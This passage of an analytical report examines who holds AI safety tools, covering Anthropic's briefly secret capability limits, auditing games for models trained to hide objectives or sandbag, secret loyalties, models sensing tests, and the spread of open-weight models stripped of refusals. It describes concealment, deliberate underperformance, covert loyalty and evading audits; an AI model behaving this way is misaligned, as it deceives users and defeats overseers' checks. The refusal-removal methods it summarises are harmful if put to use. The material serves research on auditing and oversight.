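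The policy drew a furious reaction, some of it from people who often agree with Anthropic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several responses. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it greatly strengthened the argument that safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, pointed out that the policy could hold back people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

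Howard's objection is the most serious. If the danger was the overall pace of AI development, Anthropic's own research contributed to it, and the safeguard did nothing about that. Anthropic could reply that its research came with better precautions, but it was judging both its own precautions and its competitors'. It had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. There is no evidence that the listing influenced the policy, but a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to want its rivals to slow down.

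*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a review on LessWrong, says that Anthropic had fully legitimate reasons, competitive or otherwise, to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, and that only the secrecy was a serious mistake. That seems right for ordinary business, where a company can refuse to help a competitor but should tell its customers when it is refusing them.

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now switch visibly to an older model, as they already did under the other safeguards, and developers who reach the model through their own software would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while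 it refined the new filters. It kept the restriction on frontier development, which Willison would have liked it to drop entirely.

The episode gives some support to the idea that a holder can correct itself. Anthropic disclosed the policy in its own document, dropped the secrecy in less than two days and did not blame anyone else. On 11 June it also published a revised card whose changelog records the change.

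However, the correction took a public outcry, which was possible only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy. If the system card had left out that passage, users would have seen only slightly worse answers to a few difficult questions, which are hard to tell apart from a model's normal mistakes. The people affected were also AI researchers, who read system cards and have large audiences. Ordinary voters would have been much slower to notice a slight political tilt in their chatbot and organise against it.

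Enough people worked on the plan that someone could have stopped it, but it still reached the public. The revised card describes early prototypes that made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and caused signs of apparent distress. Anthropic monitored those signs and interviewed its models about the safeguards during development. The episode is better evidence of drift than of personal abuse, because a company that worried about dangerous AI came to see secretly giving customers worse answers as a reasonable precaution.

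The revised safeguards section no longer contains the original wording or the traffic estimate, so readers have to rely on copies to learn what Anthropic first planned, such as Willison's and the one in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

### Pressure from the government

Capture is harder to identify, because a company that quietly does what a government wants may leave no public record. In the best-documented case, the company, Anthropic, refused. The US Department of Defense had been using Claude under terms that Anthropic had loosened for national security work, but which still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

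Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

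The government's stated reason is closely related to safety tools. It argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. An army that depends on a model has good reason to worry that the supplier could change or restrict the model during a war. The hidden safeguards in Fable 5 came three months after the designation, so they can't have been a reason for it, but they make the worry easier to understand.

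But the timing suggests that the government also wanted to punish Anthropic for refusing the contract term. Hegseth made the determination five days after the refusal. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. came to a different conclusion and upheld the designation, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. It held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic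 also argued that the secretary had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remained in force in the meantime.

Anthropic resisted capture in this dispute by keeping its two prohibitions and accepting the loss of government business. That is reassuring about the company, but Hegseth's instruction covered the department's AI contracts in general, so other suppliers faced the same choice and could see what had happened to Anthropic. A smaller company, or one more dependent on military contracts, might have given in. The same threat would work just as well on a company that held a steering tool the government wanted to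 use.

The export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos in June 2026 put a different kind of pressure on the company. According to the Stimson Center's account of 29 June, people suspected a political motive because the controls followed the public dispute over military use of Claude, and a government can use a measure against AI risk to discipline a company that has defied it.

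The suspicion is plausible but unproven. Amazon had reported a real weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos's hacking abilities were a genuine security concern. The controls have since ended, but they gave the government a great deal of power over Anthropic, which could not sell its best models until the matter was settled. Stimson also warns that other countries may turn to Chinese AI if they think the United States can withdraw access at will.

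Both disputes support nonplus's view that a government can still stop an AI company. But they also show that a government able to prevent a chief executive from seizing control could force a company to hand its tools to a president.

Industry can influence government too. At a White House lunch on 29 September, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment, which Trump also signed. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the right to receive reports or impose sanctions. Görgen sees this as self-regulation becoming state policy.

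This arrangement is weaker than a licensing board captured by its industry, because there was no board to capture. It also came from the administration that had imposed the export controls and had ordered federal screening of selected frontier models before release that June, so the companies do not control the White House. But under the September commitment, the directors who oversee an audit of a company's safety tools also have a duty to its shareholders, and they do not have to show the results to any public authority.

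## Can outsiders find out whether a holder has been corrupted?

Users noticed when someone tampered with Grok, and Anthropic disclosed its hidden safeguards in its own system card. A careful and dishonest holder would avoid such visible changes and disclose nothing. If outsiders could still detect abuse, leaving safety tools with a few organisations would be much safer, because a holder that expected to be caught would have good reason not to abuse them. But if detection requires the holder's own weights and tools, the holder controls the evidence outsiders need.

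Researchers have mostly studied whether an auditor can find something hidden in a model. They train a model to misbehave in some secret way, then see whether investigators who don't know the secret can work it out. But some corruption would leave nothing in the model to find. For example, a company might discover a fault and keep quiet about it, or steer the answers given only to certain customers.

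### Anthropic's auditing game

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a 2025 experiment on a version of Claude trained for the purpose. The model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders that rate answers during training, whether or not its answers were what people wanted. Anthropic taught it that these graders had 52 biases, all invented, such as scoring any recipe higher if it included chocolate, and then trained it to conceal its objective.

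Four research teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only black-box access and failed despite a lot of effort.

With only four teams, this is weaker support for giving auditors deep access than it appears. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the weights. The teams may also have differed in skill. The three winners had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from their success which of the two mattered.

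Later experiments suggest that the data mattered a great deal. People can play an auditing game only once, because they then know the answer, and Anthropic considered it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful result. Its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore tested the same game on AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Winning depended heavily on interpretability tools and a program for searching the training data.

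Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the earlier interpretability tools worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the training data. Without that data, the auditor won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The new method trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in ordinary language, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. These descriptions raised the auditor's win rate to between 12% and 15%, still without the training data.

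Outsiders can now study a similar model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the original using an open-weight Llama model and published the result with its training data. In the original game, researchers could sometimes expose the model by making it write the user's side of the conversation. This almost never worked on the new version. An interpretability tool found an internal feature that became active when the model catered to the graders' supposed biases, but nobody has tested whether an auditor would have understood what the feature meant.

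Auditors can also fail even with access to a model's internals. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing games for sandbagging*, asked a team to examine five models and say which were deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. The team used black-box methods and detectors that read the models' internal activity, and classified one model correctly. When it could also retrain the models, it classified two correctly, which is still below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

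### What AuditBench found

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations, and used two methods of training the models not to confess, with one model for each combination.

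The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model. It questioned each target, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and won if any guess was right. It played each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

With only an ordinary chat window, the investigator won 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, using many different openings written by a second AI model. Two similar tools came next, one that made the target write the user's messages (53.2%) and one that forced it to begin its answer with particular words (51.6%). None of the three requires the weights. Without the second model, all three did slightly worse than plain chat, largely because the investigator used them badly or not at all.

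White-box tools did less well. On the easiest group of targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. But on targets with the stronger training, the investigator's success rate was between three and four percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone. Steering the targets towards honesty lowered the success rate overall, to 22.3%, because the targets often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

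In one case, a white-box tool helped an investigator find a hidden behaviour but was not essential. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. In one version of the test, the investigator spotted this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. The white-box tool, which breaks internal activity into recognisable features, found some about regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator then succeeded in eight attempts. With two of the black-box tools, the investigator succeeded in 15.

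This weakens the case for making companies share their models' internals, because a company has a good argument for withholding the weights if outsiders can do better without them. The earlier *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also found black-box methods more effective, though white-box ones consistently helped.

However, "black-box" access here includes controls that the public doesn't have. Ordinary chat apps don't let people remove the chat format or write the start of the model's answer. A company could make the fairly small concession of giving auditors these controls without handing over its weights, but it could refuse. An outsider with no help from the company is closer to the 35.5% result.

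AuditBench's investigator also couldn't search the training data, which was the most useful thing the winning teams had in 2025. A team of experts or a stronger model might make better use of white-box tools than a small AI model did. In one case, the tool pointed to features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles instead of checking whether the target cheated on programming tests.

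The hardest models to audit were those trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession. They are also the most relevant here, because a corrupt holder would presumably try hard to hide what it had done. On these models, no tool, black-box or white-box, improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a model with a single narrow, planted behaviour may be easier to audit than one whose faults are more spread out.

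A newer white-box method does slightly better on AuditBench. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes each copy describe its behaviour. The add-on often works on new models made from the same original too. An investigator with this tool succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best method at 53%, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best black-box tool, so the lead may be only one percentage point.

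The add-on also often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have. AuditBench doesn't penalise these false accusations, because every target model has a hidden behaviour and the investigator gets ten guesses. An auditor of real companies would have to avoid accusing honest ones.

Suppose 10% of holders have planted something in their model, and an audit catches 60% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of honest holders. These rates are invented, though the detection rate is close to AuditBench's best result. Among 1,000 holders, the audit would flag 60 corrupt ones and 180 honest ones, so only a quarter of those flagged would be corrupt. Another 40 corrupt holders would pass, along with 720 honest ones. A pass would therefore be useful evidence but far from proof, since a holder that passed would still have about a 5% chance of being corrupt, down from 10%.

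### Secret loyalties

The planted behaviour that best fits a corrupt holder is a secret loyalty, in which the model serves one actor without operators, auditors or users being told. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls this actor the principal. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model.

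Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds the condition that someone caused the loyalty on purpose. It sorts loyalties by when they become active and what the model then does. At one extreme, a particular signal sets off one fixed action. At the other, the model looks for opportunities in every conversation and decides for itself how to help the principal.

No one has confirmed a case of deliberate secret loyalty in a model that the public uses. The closest case is Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from information the model had about who made it. If that is true, Grok 4 wasn't secretly loyal by this definition, though the effect on its users was much the same.

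Kwon and colleagues think the threat can be addressed because a secret loyalty has to favour someone in particular. An auditor can list the likely principals, such as the company's chief executive, its largest investors and its government, and test whether the model treats them differently from comparable people and organisations. For example, the auditor could ask the model for a critical article about the chief executive and another about a rival company's chief executive, and compare them. Someone with the weights could look inside the model for signs that one name has a special influence on its behaviour.

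This greatly narrows the search, but the auditor still has to list the right name and create a situation in which the loyalty matters. Inside the model, loyalty to a famous person may be hard to tell apart from ordinary knowledge about them. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box audits detected few narrow loyalties, while checks of the training data did better.

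A corrupt holder who trains a model to be secretly loyal to them may also struggle to keep that loyalty hidden. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a loyalty may generalise in ways its creator didn't intend, because nobody can predict very well what a model will learn from its training. For example, if a chatbot started praising its maker's chief executive in answers to unrelated questions, people would soon notice.

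*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also warns that someone who can tamper with a model's training might tamper with the software that monitors the model. The paper therefore advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the models they test, and to buy models from several companies. This risk of tampering is a good argument against letting a model's developer hold the only tools for checking it.

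Research on secret loyalties could help people who want to create them. When a commenter raised this, one of the researchers suggested publishing test models and the findings from studying them, but not the methods used to make them. Auditors could then practise on the models, though they would have to trust the creators' account of how the loyalty got there. That would make it harder to judge whether the models resemble anything a real holder might build.

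### The limits of looking inside

Outside auditors want access to a model's internals partly because a model may recognise a test and behave well because of it. Anthropic generated natural-language descriptions of Claude's internal activity during a test of whether it would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. Claude never said it suspected a test, but the descriptions showed signs of suspicion in 16% of cases. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% in real conversations. An auditor who saw only Claude's answers would have had no sign of this suspicion. The descriptions can be wrong, though, and sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the conversation, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

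Neel Nanda once thought that interpretability was the most realistic way to make very reliable checks, because a deceptive model can give whatever answers its examiners want to hear, but faking its internal workings should be much harder. In 2025, he argued that this reasoning holds interpretability to a lower standard than black-box testing. Models pack many concepts into the same internal numbers, and even the best tools for separating them make errors, so an examiner who finds no deception can't be confident that there is none, even if the model isn't trying to disguise its internal workings.

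Without a major breakthrough, Nanda did not expect either approach to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people. Nanda still wanted interpretability as one of several imperfect checks, because it fails in different ways from the others. If two methods each miss half of all deceptive models, and their errors are unrelated, together they would miss only a quarter.

Nanda was making a forecast about models that deceive their own developers, and was least sure of it where AI systems might do the research themselves. An outsider auditing a corrupt developer has a harder job than the one Nanda was pessimistic about, because the people who know the model best are helping to hide the problem. Auditing may still be worth trying on current models, which are probably much easier to examine than the ones Nanda had in mind.

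### What an outside auditor needs

Since no test of the model is reliable enough, an auditor also has to examine the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit, with very rough cost estimates. Several of its many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits, but the paper openly describes what the cheaper audits would miss.

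| Level | Access | What it could find | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks or months of black-box testing, plus some private documents | Obvious dangers and failed safeguards | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months of deeper access, with staff interviews and some training data | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
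| 3: high | Several years of access to all weights, training data and decisions | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks of hardware, software and staff by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

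Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Both are sensible starting points for catching mistakes. But even at the second level, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and they can't assume that about a corrupt holder. The third and fourth levels weren't feasible when the paper came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues suggested that they might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively, if serious investment began soon.

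To investigate a holder that might be lying, an auditor needs tools, weights, training records and independence.

Open-source code can supply many of the tools. Petri, which a nonprofit now maintains, is free to use, and researchers have published the AuditBench models and investigator, the introspection add-ons, and the code for Anthropic's natural-language descriptions. An auditor can read this code to see what it looks for, and the company under investigation can't take it away. But the company may still influence the result through the information it provides. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditor different resources, such as a codebase, and found that the auditor's results can depend on them.

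An auditor who has the code still needs a closed model's weights, so the company has to hand them over or let the auditor work on its machines. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that prevent leaks and stop the company from watching or influencing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system of this kind, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. The auditor must also confirm that customers get the model it examined. A fingerprint of the weights helps, but Banerjee and Aarne point out in *AI Integrity* (2026) that an attacker could leave the weights alone and change the model's system prompt, as someone did with Grok's.

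Training records may be the hardest evidence to get, because they are commercially sensitive and extremely large. The auditing games suggest they are also among the most useful. Banerjee and Aarne would like companies to record what data they used, where it came from and how they changed it, and to save snapshots of the model as it learns. They admit saving everything would probably take far too much storage. Training also doesn't give exactly the same result twice, so an auditor can't repeat it and compare. If the company wrote the records itself and could edit them later, records that showed nothing wrong would prove little. Tamper-resistant storage would help if the company started using it before anyone had something to hide.

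To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and require a waiting period for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies. From the third level up, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. The auditor also needs the right to choose its own tests and to report a refusal of access as a bad sign. Otherwise a corrupt holder could close off one part of its operations and still get a favourable report.

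Even when a model's weights are public, outsiders usually can't examine its training data, because few developers release it. Open-source code gives outsiders a good way to question a closed model, but the company decides whether they can look any further.

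## What malicious users gain from release, and how long restriction stops them

Publishing a model's weights and tools lets outsiders examine it without the owner's help, which they usually need when a model is closed. But malicious people get the weights and tools too. The added risk depends on what those people could already do and on how long secrecy would have delayed them.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause by other means. An open model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if a library book explains it equally well. They want researchers to establish how serious a threat already is, and how well existing defences handle it, before asking what an open model changes. They reviewed research on several kinds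 of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to assess marginal risk.

The code for the steering method published in *Science* is public, and an attacker can use it to weaken a downloaded model's refusals. But it adds very little for an attacker who only wants a model that doesn't refuse, because there are other ways to get one. The attacker could retrain the model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) mentions a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Downloading a copy that someone else has already altered is even easier.

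If the steering code gives attackers little that is new, it may not give testers much either, because testers also have substitutes. In the AuditBench experiments, an AI investigator did better with extra control over the chat format than with tools that read a model's internal activity.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) argued that publishing knowledge helps attackers less if they would have got it anyway, and helps defenders more if they can understand it and use it to put a fix in place. Computer security researchers often publish the flaws they find because they believe this helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same about their own work, because many of the harms AI makes possible can't be fixed with a patch the way a software flaw can.

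This standard gives different results for the two halves of the steering method, detecting false statements and weakening refusals. Attackers have little use for the detector, while testers can start using it the day it is released. Weakening refusals helps attackers immediately, and no fix will reach models people have already downloaded. But both halves rely on the same internal pattern, so the researchers could hardly have published one without the other.

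### Models without their safeguards

People have also used interpretability research to remove refusals from open-weight models. Sokhansanj searched for such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, using words such as "uncensored". The search found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) uploaded by September 2025, with about 43 million recorded downloads. These repositories are a small part of the site, which has more than 2 million models. The search terms also included "roleplay", so some of the models may be intended mainly for fiction.

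Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations, to 20 of the modified models and to five originals that still had their safeguards. On average, the original models complied, fully or partly, with 19.2% of the requests, and the modified models with 80.0%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and on a sample of 300, its judgments of whether the model had complied almost always matched a human's.

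The gap is probably too large to be explained by Sokhansanj's choice of models, though comparing each modified model with its own original would have been a better test. Small models were sometimes as compliant as models five times their size, so people don't need expensive hardware to run a model that will agree to almost anything. Some requests were written with Chinese regulations in mind, so a few of the answers counted as unsafe might be ones a dissident would want.

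A later survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but other people's copies still circulate. Taking down an original restricts access even less, because each one has been repackaged 2.4 times on average.

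The survey also contains something close to a natural experiment on publishing a tool. Removing a model's safeguards took some knowledge of how models work inside until late 2025, when a free program automated it. People published about 89 new stripped models a month before the program came out and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

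The program doesn't explain all of this growth. It accounted for 54% of new stripped models in early 2026, so about 155 of the 338 new models a month came from other methods. Those 155 alone are well above the earlier monthly average, though that average covers 22 months and would obscure any growth near the end of that period. Even so, the program seems to have had a large effect without revealing any new science. It made an existing method easy to use, an effect that a test of marginal risk would have missed if it considered only whether the knowledge was already public.

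More stripped models did not clearly lead to more use. 10a Labs also looked for applications built on them, such as chatbots, and found that new applications began multiplying in mid-2025, months before the program came out. The timing fits better with the growth of a service that lets people install a model with one command. If the service drove the increase, people trying to limit misuse should worry less about how many stripped models exist than about how easy they are to run.

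### From compliance to harm

A model that complies with a request for help with a crime may still give no useful help. Its instructions can be wrong, or repeat what the first page of a web search would have shown. Sokhansanj's test measured whether models complied, and a small model can comply with a request to explain difficult chemistry but get the chemistry wrong. Real harm requires a correct answer that is hard to get elsewhere, and a person who acts on it.

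Downloads are also a poor guide to how many people use these models. Hugging Face counts another download each time someone fetches the same model onto a new rented computer. It publishes no figures for individual users, and 837 of the repositories had no download figures. The total of 43 million downloads is only slightly higher than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

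Applications are somewhat closer to actual use. 10a Labs found 1,643 of them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and classified 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they appeared to be designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. An AI model classified them and nobody checked its accuracy, so the 25% is a rough figure. It also doesn't measure whether anyone has used the programs to harm someone. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, or around seven each, so most probably had a very small audience.

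The evidence of harm from image models is much better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The marginal risk is clear, because a company that runs an image generator can filter requests and report the people who make them, but it can do neither when a model runs on someone's own computer. The people who made this material needed open weights and a way to modify them, and neither required interpretability tools.

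The evidence on other crimes is less complete. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI as well documented, but says that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. It also describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies, which can monitor their own services but not models run on private computers, so misuse of open models is likely to be undercounted.

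Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, an article for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats the spread of open AI among malicious non-state groups as a growing risk that policy hasn't kept up with. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* points out that language models spread under different conditions from armed drones, because they need different computing power, data and skilled people. A terrorist group can copy a model for free but has to buy or build every drone. The group still needs someone who can use the model well, and there is little public evidence on how many terrorist groups have such a person.

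### The older dispute over hacking tools

Computer security has a much longer record of publishing tools that help both sides. In 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that searched networks for known weaknesses. Critics feared it would help intruders more than the people who ran the networks. In 2003, H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a collection of working attacks that anyone could run. Supporters replied that criminals already had such attacks and companies were more likely to fix a flaw once somebody could demonstrate it.

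Both groups were right about who would use the tools. Metasploit became standard equipment for testers whom companies pay to break into their systems, but criminals and spies used it too. In 2020, the security company Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 servers used to control hacked computers, 1,122 of them running Metasploit. That year, Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer traced openly published hacking code through samples of real malware and found that attackers ranging from minor criminals to state-backed groups had used it.

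The owner of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for the same kind of testing, vets customers before selling to them. This clearly did not keep the tool away from criminals, who used stolen and cracked copies. In 2020, Recorded Future found 1,441 servers running it, more than for the free Metasploit. Some of those servers may have belonged to honest testers, and criminals may have preferred Cobalt Strike because it was better. In June 2024, police forces working with Europol reported 690 internet addresses linked to unlicensed copies, and service providers shut down 593 of them within a week.

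Cobalt Strike leaked because customers ran it on their own machines, so its history is a stronger argument against giving approved users a copy of a tool than against letting them use a hosted service.

Neither history shows how much risk release adds, because nobody knows what attackers would have written for themselves if Metasploit had never existed. The comparison also slightly understates the risk of open release for AI models, since a published software attack loses most of its value once people install the patch, while an altered model keeps working for as long as someone has a copy.

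### How long a lead lasts

Secrecy can still be worthwhile if it gives defenders enough time to prepare. Diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, and the best measurements of it are for AI systems that find and fix software flaws. For *SoK*, a November 2026 review, Lbath, Suri and colleagues searched more than 50,000 sources for the dates when AI systems first did this work on real software without human help. AI agents did most of the reading and scoring, and two of the authors reviewed all the dated results.

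The review separates systems whose results were mostly right from those that were right about as often as an expert. It then measures how long a system that anyone could sign up for and an open-weight model each took to match the first system of any kind.

| Task | Standard reached | Months until a public service matched it | Months until an open-weight model matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Mostly right | 5.0 | 9.9 |
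| Finding flaws | Expert | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| Proving that a flaw is real | Mostly right | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Proving that a flaw is real | Expert | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| Writing a patch | Mostly right | 0.2 | 9.5 (indirect evidence) |
| Checking a patch | Mostly right | 6.4 | 11.8 (indirect evidence) |

Some of these figures depend on a single early report. The 8.9-month lag for a public service, for example, could be as short as 0.2 months without the earliest source at one end or the other. Lbath and colleagues also regard the lags as upper limits, because a model may have a capability for months before anyone tries it on real software and publishes the result.

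Benchmarks avoid that problem by giving different models the same tasks. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched the scores of closed ones about eight months later (range 5.4 to 10 months). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a shorter gap in July 2026, when the leading open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Lbath and colleagues report that Epoch AI's estimate is also between four and seven months.

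Part of AISI's result comes from 70 narrow tasks, on which the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict how future open models will compare. The rest of its evidence comes from longer simulated attacks on only a few test networks. AISI's earlier estimate of the gap across all kinds of ability, taken from outside data, was four to eight months.

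The open-weight GLM 5.3 came out in August 2026, four months after Project Glasswing's first partners got Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 produced a complete working attack on a browser engine in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had forecast in June that open models would catch up in 6 to 12 months. On this test, one did so in about two months, though the gap may well be larger on other tasks.

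Whether four to eight months is enough depends on how fast defenders work. In a sample of 1,417 flaws reported privately to software makers since 2016, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year. Customers then have to install the fix, and in large organisations one for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Adding these figures is crude, because they come from different studies and measure different things, but the total suggests that full protection takes nine or ten months, longer than most estimates of the lead. Defenders can do better than that by fixing the most exposed systems first.

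Most flaws that AI systems find in other people's software also go unfixed for a long time. When the counts were taken, outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that large programmes sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those in small batches that people had selected and checked. By Shevlane and Dafoe's standard, this weakens the case for giving defenders a powerful tool for finding flaws early, unless they also get help with repairs.

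Attackers don't appear to have become much faster so far either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Among flaws added to the list within 90 days of being published, the median time from publication to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Meanwhile, the number of published flaws more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026.

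Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations. Defenders may have coped with the extra findings, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that such lists record. GLM 5.3 had been out for less than three months when the review's data ended, so the flat trend does not prove that open models are harmless.

Wider access has probably brought in new defenders. In the same records, 10,326 different people and groups received public credit for finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to first-time finders. Few records include the tool used, so AI's share of this growth is unknown. But a short list of approved partners can't provide this kind of benefit.

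Nobody has measured a comparable lag for safety tools. It could be shorter than for models, since a rival team wouldn't need a data centre to rediscover something like the *Science* method. It could also be much longer if few people are looking. The lag for models matters for tools too, because old steering code can work on new open models.

### Who is delayed

An average lag can hide large differences between people. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal a model's weights within weeks, while a small hospital has to wait until someone publishes a similar model that it can afford to run. Commey (2026) models this problem mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drawing on marginal risk and the balance between attackers and defenders.

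The model has three groups of users. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute when a developer withholds its AI model. Opportunistic attackers do harm only if access is easy. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect software and systems. The developer can keep the AI model under controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publish it with removable safeguards, or publish it with hardly any safeguards.

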